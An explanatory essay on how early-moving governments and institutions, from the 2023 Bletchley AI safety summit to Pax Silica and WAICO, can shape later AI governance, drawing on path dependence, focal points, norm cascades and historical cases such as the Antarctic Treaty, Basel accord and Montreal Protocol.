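# How a few early-moving states and institutions can shape later AI governance

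## What is early leadership in AI governance, and who can exercise it?

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including Britain, attended. The meeting led to further summits, a recurring scientific report and several government institutes for testing AI systems.

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and informal understandings through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. No worldwide treaty covers the subject, and no international body has general authority over it. Some existing arrangements began with a handful of governments that did not wait for the others. Early leadership is action that a few states or institutions take before general agreement exists, in order to shape later arrangements.

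Leadership is defined partly by intention. Climate policy researchers distinguish leaders, who want others to follow, from pioneers, who change their own conduct for their own reasons and may or may not set an example. A government that tests AI models only to protect its own ministries is a pioneer. If it publishes its methods and presses other governments to adopt them, it is trying to lead. The distinction is less clear in practice, since other countries may copy a law that legislators wrote only for their own.

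A precedent is an early text, body or practice that later rule-makers copy, cite or build on. It need not bind anyone, although lawyers often reserve the word for decisions that bind later courts. As a small example, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, ends with the participants saying that they look forward to meeting again in 2024. This created no legal duty, but a week later British ministers told Parliament, in the *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit.

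Soft law consists of declarations, codes and commitments that are not legally binding. The Bletchley Declaration is a very soft example because it lets each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, and encourages developers to be open about dangerous capabilities without requiring it. Speed is a large part of soft law's appeal. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Carnegie Endowment judged that treaties would be impossible on many AI questions in the short and medium term. It expected progress to start from non-binding declarations, which international organisations could then gradually absorb.

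Formalising a recurring activity means giving it a mandate, members, a secretariat and procedures that outlast any one host. Nobody did this at the Bletchley summit. Minilateral arrangements involve a small, selected group of states. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, is the clearest example. Bletchley was almost too large to count as minilateral, since its guests included Kenya, Indonesia and China as well as Britain's usual allies.

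A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change. The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 tied the term to "today's most advanced models", and a system that qualified then would not come close in late 2026. (They also included some narrow systems, built for specific tasks, where those could cause harm.) A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain launched the first at the time of the summit as the AI Safety Institute and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, the law firm Bird & Bird described the institute's original job as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and setting up channels for sharing information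 at home and abroad.

### Power, brokering and ideas

In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young argued that leadership explains much of why some attempts to build an international institution succeed while others fail. He distinguished three forms of it. Structural leaders use a state's power, such as its wealth or its control of something others need, as leverage in a negotiation. Entrepreneurial leaders act as brokers, framing the issues, finding terms that several parties can accept and bringing those parties together to negotiate. Intellectual leaders use ideas to change how the parties understand the problem. Young set aside a fourth form, charismatic leadership, because he saw no evidence that it played a significant role in bargaining between states.

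The United States has exercised structural leadership through Pax Silica, its coalition on AI and the supply chains behind it. It has a lot to bargain with. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $763 billion for total US investment in AI, against $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. The State Department convened the first Pax Silica summit in December 2025. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They set out a common understanding of which technologies count as sensitive and resolved to create working groups on supply chains, security and other topics. The same text would probably have attracted few signatures if it had come from a country with little to offer or withhold.

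But power does not automatically lead to leadership. The United States already had the strongest AI companies in 2023, yet Britain convened the first AI safety summit.

Britain's role at Bletchley is the obvious AI example of entrepreneurial leadership. Britain had a much smaller AI industry than either the United States or China, yet its government got both to agree to one text, lined up the next hosts and persuaded companies to accept some independent testing of their coming models. Most of these details come from ministers' own statement to the UK Parliament, in which they also claimed that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The list of participants supports the claim that Britain acted as a broker, but it is not enough to show whether Britain became a global leader on AI safety.

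The best example of intellectual leadership is the scientific report that Britain commissioned at the same summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired it, supported by a group of academics and an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. If officials in thirty countries learn about AI risk from the same document, they are likely to use its categories in later negotiations. That influence is hard to separate from the influence of whoever pays for the work. Young thought that interested parties try to control ideas, but that ideas can still act as an independent force.

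His scheme needs two adjustments before it fits AI. He deliberately focused on individual leaders, whereas most writing on AI governance treats whole governments as leaders. He also judged success mainly by whether bargaining produced an agreement that all parties could accept. He recognised that leaders affect the timing and content of agreements too, and for early leadership those effects matter at least as much. A government may move first mainly to influence the wording, regardless of who eventually signs.

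Young also thought that much of what leadership achieves comes from its different forms working together, and the Bletchley meeting supports this fairly well. The British government acted as broker. Ministers told the UK Parliament that ideas about the risks reached participants through a discussion paper and through demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team. The American and Chinese governments and the companies that owned the models held much of the power. If any of these had been missing, the meeting would probably have produced little.

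### What different actors bring

Some governments are better placed than others to lead early. Kerry and colleagues observe that the centres of AI research and development are located where governments moved early at home and are now building cooperation abroad. States that host frontier developers start in the strongest position, because they can regulate those companies directly or get them to make commitments. In July 2023, for example, the Biden administration agreed voluntary safeguards, including security testing, with seven leading AI companies. These states also have something close to a veto on some questions. Kerry and colleagues argue that no broad consensus on the military use of AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

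A large market gives a government another kind of leverage, since companies anywhere will adapt their products to keep selling there. The EU is the standard example. Europe has plenty of AI researchers but, according to Kerry and colleagues, does not produce the start-ups that draw investment on the American scale. It does have customers, and a binding AI Act, backed by fines, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. The EU also follows the lead of others, as when the European Commission signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration on its behalf in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

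Few governments have the expertise to test a frontier model themselves. Those that do can teach the others, and they can talk to developers without relying entirely on the developers' own account. Middle-sized states can develop this expertise, which is part of why Britain invested in it. But testers need access to the models. At Bletchley, the companies present agreed to work with the new British institute on tests before release. Without such agreements, an institute can examine only models that are already on the market.

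Conveners can get rivals to attend, provide staff and money, and partly set the agenda, but they don't control what participants do at the event. India hosted the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the first of the series in the Global South, and formally joined Pax Silica on the sidelines, according to the Lokmat Times article *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

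International organisations move more slowly but have permanent staff, established procedures and, in some cases, nearly every state as a member. In 2021, all 193 states that were then members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 but had still not adopted the recommendation as of March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie argues for narrow coalitions on the grounds that some tasks may be feasible only among states that share values, have the relevant capabilities or can act faster than a universal body. It also acknowledges that such coalitions bring overlap and incoherence, and that dissatisfied states are free to set up bodies of their own.

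Companies hold the models and most of the knowledge about them. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies at the British government's prompting. These were forerunners of what are now usually called safety frameworks, in which a developer publicly states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Companies also supply ideas for institutions. In spring 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI proposed a superintelligence equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. Within a year, Carnegie found, the search for a single institution had faded. A company can lead early much as a government can, but it has a commercial interest in the result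 and can usually drop a voluntary policy when it chooses.

### The main bodies and processes

Most of the bodies in the table below date from 2023 or later. "The Network" is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national safety institutes and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. "The UN Scientific Panel" is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel and the UN Global Dialogue, a forum for governments, both originated in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

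The figures in three of the rows need explanation. Kerry and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had signed its AI convention, along with 36 other states. That cannot be correct, because the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives later signature dates for several members, including Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June 2026.

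China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, but no country had formally announced membership until the signing in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The date the agreement takes effect is unclear. It is 26 November 2026 according to the Russian news site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), but the article gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement, so that may be the date of the decree alone.

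The count for Pax Silica comes from ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) and covers only its main declaration. A separate statement on access to AI had 35 signatories.

| Body or process | Founded | Founders | Membership | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | OECD members and partner countries | 47 adherents, including the EU (May 2024) | Non-binding recommendation |
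| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | G7, under Japan's presidency | G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary principles and code of conduct |
| Summit series | November 2023 | United Kingdom | No fixed membership; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley | Non-binding declarations |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | United Kingdom, with the Bletchley participants | Independent experts; advisory panel of about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN (2025) | Advisory, no legal force |
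| The Network | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Ten members at launch | Voluntary cooperation, no treaty |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Council of Europe | Signatories include the EU, Canada, Japan and Israel; the EU ratified in May 2026 | Treaty, binding on its parties once in force |
| UN Scientific Panel | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | 40 experts | General Assembly resolution; advisory |
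| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Open to all UN member states | General Assembly resolution; no power to make rules |
| WAICO | July 2026 | China and other first signatories | 38 founding members (November 2026) | Intergovernmental organisation under a treaty |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | United States | 25 signatories of the main declaration (August 2026) | Political declaration |

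A small group of governments can try to shape later AI governance by working through several of these bodies at once. Three strategies stand out, and each builds on work begun at the Bletchley summit. Governments can turn the occasional summits into a standing process with a mandate and a secretariat. They can coordinate scientific assessments of what AI systems can do and what harm might follow. They can also link their safety institutes into a testing network, so that one country can use another's test results.

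## Why would later rules follow what a few states did first?

All three strategies depend on other governments building on what a few have started, rather than ignoring it or setting up something of their own. Research on institutions offers at least four reasons why they might. An existing body may be easier to extend than to replace. A rule that everyone already knows may be the easiest to agree on. States may start copying one another once enough of them have adopted a practice. And a small group may be able to write a stricter rule than a large one could, then admit the others. This research was about subjects such as computer standards, women's suffrage and trade, so it makes sense to try the ideas on older cases, where the outcome is known, before applying them to AI.

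### Extending a body that already exists

Social scientists use the term "path dependence" loosely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) separates two meanings. In the broad one, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. In the narrow one, each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Early leaders who want later rules to follow theirs need the narrow kind, since the broad kind includes early moves that provoke a reaction in the opposite direction. For example, a coalition that drives its rivals to found their own has affected later events but hasn't set much of a precedent.

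Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 101 balls, a single draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what level, and a second urn would probably settle at a different one. If one colour were better, the procedure would not favour it. Lock-in is the point at which an early choice has become too hard to reverse, whether or not it was a good one.

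Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce the same pattern in real life as in the urn. High set-up costs encourage people to stick with one option. People get better at using a system the longer they use it. Many options become more useful as others choose them too. And people tend to back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Following the economic historian Douglass North, Pierson argues that all four apply to institutions. For an AI testing body, the set-up costs would include negotiating a mandate, hiring scarce staff and building secure facilities. Over time, its staff would learn which tests work and how to deal with developers. A government that dislikes how the body operates would have to weigh the trouble of changing it against that of building another from scratch.

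The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have attacked this line of argument. They hold that markets usually prevent bad early choices from sticking, because investors can profit by backing a better option. They add that if nobody could have known better at the time, it makes little sense to call the result inefficient. Pierson grants that this is true to some extent of firms choosing technologies. But nobody can patent an international institution and collect the returns from an improved version. He also thinks that competition corrects mistakes less well in politics, that politicians have shorter time horizons than investors, and that most political institutions have a built-in bias towards the status quo.

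Pierson's account of politics is a good guide to whether poor institutions can survive. It is less helpful on how hard it would be for members to leave an AI institution, because it relies heavily on authority and legally binding rules. Nobody can compel a state to attend an AI summit, and if the summit has no secretariat, a government that stops attending loses very little.

The Antarctic Treaty is a useful test because there was a serious attempt to replace it. Twelve states, all active in Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, signed it in December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. It set territorial claims aside, banned military activity and let members inspect one another's stations. Other states could join, but only those doing substantial research in Antarctica gained a vote. The members later added agreements on seals (1972), marine life (1980)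 and environmental protection (1991). The 1991 agreement created a Committee for Environmental Protection. *International AI Institutions*, a review of possible models for AI bodies, describes the committee as a promising example because it combines expert advice with risk management, and says that writers on AI have overlooked it.

In 1983 Malaysia began a campaign at the UN to put Antarctica under a universal regime. The Antarctic Treaty's members kept their system and gave votes to India and Brazil that year and to China in 1985, which removed some of the most important potential opponents. Malaysia itself joined the treaty in 2011. More than 50 states now belong, and 29 of them have votes.

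All this is roughly what Pierson's argument predicts, although sunk costs can't fully explain it, since the members managed without a permanent secretariat until 2004. The forum lasted, but the treaty did not lock in particular rules, even on mining, one of the most valuable questions before it. Its members spent six years negotiating a convention to regulate mining, adopted it in 1988, abandoned it after Australia and France turned against it, and banned mining altogether in 1991.

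### Settling on the rule that everyone can see

Two of Arthur's conditions, the benefits of matching others and the effect of expectations, also underlie an older idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer was inherently better than the alternatives, but each person picked what they expected the other to expect. Schelling called such solutions focal points and argued that they also matter when people can talk, because negotiators who need some agreement often settle on a round number, a river as a boundary, or whatever they did last time.

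An invented example shows when later states follow an early choice. Two countries need a common format for reporting AI test results. The first prefers format A and the second prefers format B. Each gains 3 points if both use its preferred format, 2 points if both use the other's, and nothing if they differ. Suppose several institutes already use A. Each country then expects the other to choose A, and the second country adopts it too, because 2 points are better than none. Now suppose the second country could use B on its own and still gain 2.5 points. It then has no reason to adopt A, however well known A is. A country with a large home market and its own AI developers may well be in this position.

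In banking, most countries did need a common rule. After several bank failures, including that of Herstatt in West Germany in June 1974, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of wealthy economies, set up the Basel Committee. Its members worried that banks with little capital of their own (roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses) could undercut more cautious competitors abroad. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal for capital requirements. Japan later accepted a similar approach, and in July 1988 the committee published an accord under which international banks would hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Although the accord had no legal force, more than 100 countries eventually adopted it, most of which had no seat on the committee. China, India and Brazil joined the committee only in 2009.

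The 8% figure has some features of a focal point. No theory of banking produces that exact number, and once the largest financial centres had adopted it, any country that chose a lower one had to explain why. But those centres also had power, because a bank that wanted to do business in New York or London had good reason to meet the standard even if its own government thought it was wrong. It is therefore hard to tell from the Basel case how much the standard spread because it was visible and how much because banks wanted access to large markets.

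The 1988 Basel accord also shows what founders can gain. Banks generally needed no capital against a loan to the government of an OECD country, but they needed the full 8% against a foreign-currency loan to most other governments. The countries that wrote the rule had made their own borrowing look safer. As in Antarctica, the institution lasted longer than its early rules. The committee replaced much of the accord's content in 2004 and again in 2010, after the financial crisis.

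### When states start copying one another

Governments sometimes adopt rules that bring them no obvious benefit, which cost and convenience don't explain. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argue that norms, which they define as standards of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, tend to develop in three stages. First, committed promoters, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. Then, past a tipping point, many other governments follow because of pressure to conform, desire for international legitimacy and their leaders' concern for their own standing. Finally, people take the standard for granted and stop debating it. For example, few governments today debate whether medical staff should have protection in war. That norm goes back to Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman whose experience at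 the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross.

Promoters of a new norm nearly always need an organisation to work from, and the organisation affects what they promote. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's research on the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. The founders of a network of AI safety institutes might hope for something similar. At the World Bank, by contrast, professional training hindered new norms on poverty, because its many economists resisted projects whose benefits they could not quantify.

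The best numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Convention, an American meeting on women's rights in 1848, and 1930. Some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country acted without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards some governments acted without facing any. The first countries to adopt women's suffrage were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them a great power. Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

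Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them. They find a similar fraction in the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, which had the support of 60 states by May 1997. That December, more than 120 states signed the Ottawa treaty banning the weapons. Which states adopt a norm also matters, and Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced landmines, and their decisions to support the ban probably helped to bring on the rush of support in late 1997. The norm spread although the United States stayed out. Great-power opposition may even have helped, since it gave middle-sized states a chance to lead.

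The one-third figure rests on few cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. Many new norms never reach a tipping point. Tipping can also partly reverse. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

Counting states may be the wrong way to judge whether an AI norm has taken hold. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, more than the membership of either Pax Silica or WAICO. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics passed that mark on the day its members adopted it, but it would be hard to argue that governments now take its contents for granted. A norm that developers should let outsiders test frontier models before release would directly affect only the few countries that host such developers. Nearly all of those would be critical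 states, and broad support elsewhere would not make up for their absence. Finnemore and Sikkink offer a more practical sign that a norm exists, which is that governments feel obliged to justify breaking it. The United States, for example, explained at length why it still needed landmines in Korea. If a government that skips an AI test feels it has to explain why, the testing norm has begun to work.

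### Starting small and admitting others later

The three explanations so far concern what happens after a few states have acted. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, consider how many states should act together at first. They argue that it can be rational for an international organisation to begin with far fewer members than its designers eventually want, as many do, because an organisation that starts small and grows will tend to reach deeper commitments than one that includes every state from the start.

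Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, gives a simplified version of their model. Eleven states are ranked by how much pollution they want to allow, with the strictest first, and those that join vote on one limit for all members. Under simple majority voting, the members adopt the limit that the middle member prefers. If all eleven states join, that is the sixth state's preference. If only the first five join, it is the third state's, which is much stricter. The five can then admit the other states as they become willing to accept that limit.

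Consensus makes the effect stronger. In an invented example, five states are negotiating a rule on hazardous AI systems. The rule's stringency, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the hazard that a state removes by obeying it. State A wants 80, B wants 70, C wants 60, D wants 30 and E wants 10. Members do only what the rule requires, and states outside the agreement do nothing. Since every member must consent, the group adopts the lowest figure that any member wants. All five states together would adopt a rule of 10, while A, B and C on their own would adopt 60.

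Suppose the three go ahead and offer members shared test results and easier access to one another's markets. D still dislikes a rule of 60, but the benefits are now worth more to it than the extra cost, so it joins. D has to accept the existing rule before it joins. If the members reopen the rule when D arrives, D can insist on 30, and the first three will have weakened their own commitments in order to gain a member.

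| Members | Rule | Hazard removed if each state produces a fifth of it | Hazard removed if E produces 90% of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| A, B and C | 60 | 36% | 4.5% |
| A, B, C and D, with D accepting the existing rule | 60 | 48% | 6% |
| A, B, C and D, with the rule reopened for D | 30 | 24% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the other four states produce 2.5% each. With E outside, the successful coalition of four removes less of the hazard than the weak rule joined by all five. If E's share of the hazard is *h*, the four remove 60 × (1 − *h*) per cent of the total, while the agreement of all five removes 10%. The coalition therefore removes more only if E produces less than five sixths of the hazard, or about 83%. If E produces all of it and never joins, the coalition achieves nothing directly, however strict its rule. The threshold is lower if developers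 respond to the rule by moving to E.

Gilligan objects that the whole trade-off comes from assuming that every member must follow the same rule, which many treaties don't require. If all five states joined and each could commit to its own figure, the agreement would remove 50% of the hazard when they produce equal shares, and 15% when E produces 90%. Both beat every row in the table. (This assumes A will still do 80 while E does only 10, which A's own companies might resist.) Gilligan concludes that for problems of this kind founders should invite widely, and that keeping states out just reduces the number that cooperate. He points out that the designers of the postwar economic system did this. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) soon admitted India, one of the most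 protectionist states in the world.

Which model fits AI depends on the subject. If countries want to rely on one another's test results, they need nearly identical methods, and a reluctant member can weaken those methods. But countries can easily make different commitments on how much to spend on safety research or how strictly to license developers. Adding members may cause problems in either case. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, raises the possibility that a regime with no trade-off at its founding develops one as it grows, particularly if it decides by consensus.

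People who argue for starting modestly most often cite the ozone treaties. In the mid-1980s Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States pressed for international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits, but it committed its members to cooperate on research and set out a procedure for adding protocols. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments used the Vienna procedure to adopt the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century.

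The protocol took effect in January 1989. In 1990 its members agreed to phase the chemicals out completely by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, much as D does in the example. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified both treaties.

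But the Montreal Protocol's initial members, which Gilligan puts at 29 states and the European Community, together accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption. The protocol could not take effect until countries with at least two thirds of consumption had ratified it, and it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. So it is good evidence that commitments can deepen over time, but weaker evidence for keeping reluctant states out, since no states were kept out.

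The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, comes closer to the pure strategy. The G7 founded it in Paris in July 1989 with 16 members, and it issued 40 recommendations the following year. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions and warned banks everywhere to be careful in dealing with them. Russia, which was on the list, changed its laws, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. The task force suspended Russia in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the standards.

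The two cases differ in whether members could deny an agreement's benefits to outsiders, a distinction Gilligan draws. A country that ignored Montreal still enjoyed a thicker ozone layer, which is why the trade restrictions and the fund mattered, whereas one that ignored the task force risked losing easy access to foreign banks. On AI, members can withhold chips, models and test results, but not the lower risk of a global accident. Even a powerful leader has to consider how each partial deal affects those still outside. *Negotiating Free Trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman, 2004) models a leading country that can bargain with others one at a time or all at once, and finds that the better choice depends on these effects.

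### The Baruch Plan and the precedents people forget

The United States tried to set the first international rules for nuclear weapons while it was still the only country that had them. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with a plan under which an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

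Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that governments would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out the controls. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

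Baruch had a detailed text, a forum, the most powerful state in the world and a large majority, but he lacked a second critical state that preferred this agreement to none. The Soviet government expected to have its own bomb before long, and it did not trust inspectors from an authority that its rivals would dominate. Like the country that can do well enough with format B, it could manage without the agreement. Baruch also asked for nearly everything at once, so the parties had no working body to extend and no experience of inspecting one another. Some of the plan's ideas returned in a weaker form in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. But the agency grew more directly out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and it would be a stretch to call Baruch's plan its precedent.

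People remember the Baruch Plan, which failed, because it concerned the atomic bomb. Most failed first moves are forgotten, and this distorts the evidence for all four mechanisms. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), one of the larger collections of lessons for AI, draws on case studies of the aviation, nuclear and financial bodies, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, all of which still exist. Studying surviving institutions is a reasonable way to learn how successful ones work, but it can't show how often early ones succeed. If only ten of a hundred early bodies survived, a study of those ten would still make early bodies look durable.

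Some early rules fail to attract wide support. In 1979 the UN adopted the Moon Agreement, which built on the widely accepted Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and came from the same forum. Fewer than 20 states have been party to it at any one time, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Most states weren't interested, even though the agreement had a visible text and a successful predecessor.

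The conditions that make a first agreement possible may also produce the later ones. By the late 1980s, chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs within reach and the ozone hole had alarmed the public, so governments might have reached something like the Montreal Protocol by 1990 even without the Vienna Convention. The Antarctic case is somewhat stronger evidence that early agreements shape later ones, because Malaysia had proposed a real alternative and the existing treaty prevailed. But it is a single case, and it concerned a continent without a permanent population.

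### How AI differs from the older cases

The political setting has changed since governments founded many of these bodies. Microsoft observes that formal treaties were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War, when governments set up the civil aviation organisation. *International AI Institutions* warns that analogies with old organisations can underestimate how much states now prefer extending existing institutions and norms to creating new ones. This preference fits Pierson's argument well, but it doesn't necessarily help early leaders on AI, because governments may choose to extend the OECD or the UN's telecommunications agency rather than anything that began at Bletchley.

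Private companies build most of these AI systems, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that they do so with too little transparency. Private companies also made CFCs and ran the banks that the Basel accord covered, but bank supervisors already had legal powers to examine a bank's books when they began to negotiate with one another. Most governments have no comparable powers over AI developers. A coalition of states that adopts a common rule may still depend on the companies to find out whether anyone is following it. Carnegie also says that competition among leading companies and between major powers gives them a strong incentive not to accept rules at all.

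AI technology also changes much faster. A CFC molecule in 1997 was the same as one in 1987, so the rules could concentrate on quantities. An AI test that identifies a dangerous model one year may be useless the next, which weakens the case for investing in any particular test and makes it more harmful to lock in a mistaken one. Careful design can help. The Montreal Protocol let its members tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without new ratification. An AI agreement could create a lasting body whose rules expire quickly, and the Antarctic and Basel examples suggest that the body is more likely to last than the rules anyway.

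Verification is probably the largest difference. Antarctic Treaty members can inspect one another's stations, and countries can't hide CFC emissions for long because scientists measure the gases in the open air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI is harder to check. Outsiders can often spot a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they can't tell from these which model a company is training there or how carefully it has tested that model. In the example of the five states, A couldn't tell whether C was really doing 60, so it might reasonably refuse to do 60 itself, even within a small group of states that all claimed to want the same thing.

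## How can a series of summits become a standing process?

Three summits have followed the one at Bletchley, and two countries have agreed to host the next two. That is a fair record for a series with no members, staff or rules. But each host has chosen its own guests and subject, and the later summits have kept little of the original agenda.

### What each host changed

Britain limited the Bletchley agenda to the safety of the most capable AI systems. On the first day, ministers from all the invited countries, including China, agreed to the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, without China, backed a separate statement on safety testing.

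South Korea and Britain kept this format when they hosted the Seoul summit together in May 2024, with the leaders meeting by video, but they added promises from companies. Developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including one Chinese company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, call this the first genuinely global agreement among developers of advanced AI. The Chinese government attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the ministers' statement.

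France's summit in February 2025, the third in the series, broadened the subject with tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. The organisers expected more than 90 countries. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a critical account from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room, after an opening address that dismissed existential risk as science fiction. It cites a Times report that the American government insisted the summit's statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text did discuss sustainability and the UN's work. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the United States and Britain declined. Britain had started the series, but its government said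 the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

India's summit in February 2026 was larger still, with about 118 countries taking part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ, mainly because governments kept joining afterwards. The first count was 88, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), published on 24 February. A list from India's Ministry of External Affairs also includes Colombia, which implies a total of 92. This time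 the United States endorsed the declaration, as did China, Britain and Russia.

The AI Impact Summit's declaration (2026) was easy to endorse. In it, governments "recognize" or "take note of" about nine voluntary principles, playbooks and platforms, on matters such as retraining workers and saving energy. A short passage on secure and trusted AI commends voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not mention Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, the safety report or the next summit. New Delhi would probably not have hosted a summit without Bletchley, but its declaration shows little if any trace of the Bletchley text. Companies also made new voluntary commitments, including one to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Fortune (2026) described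 the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

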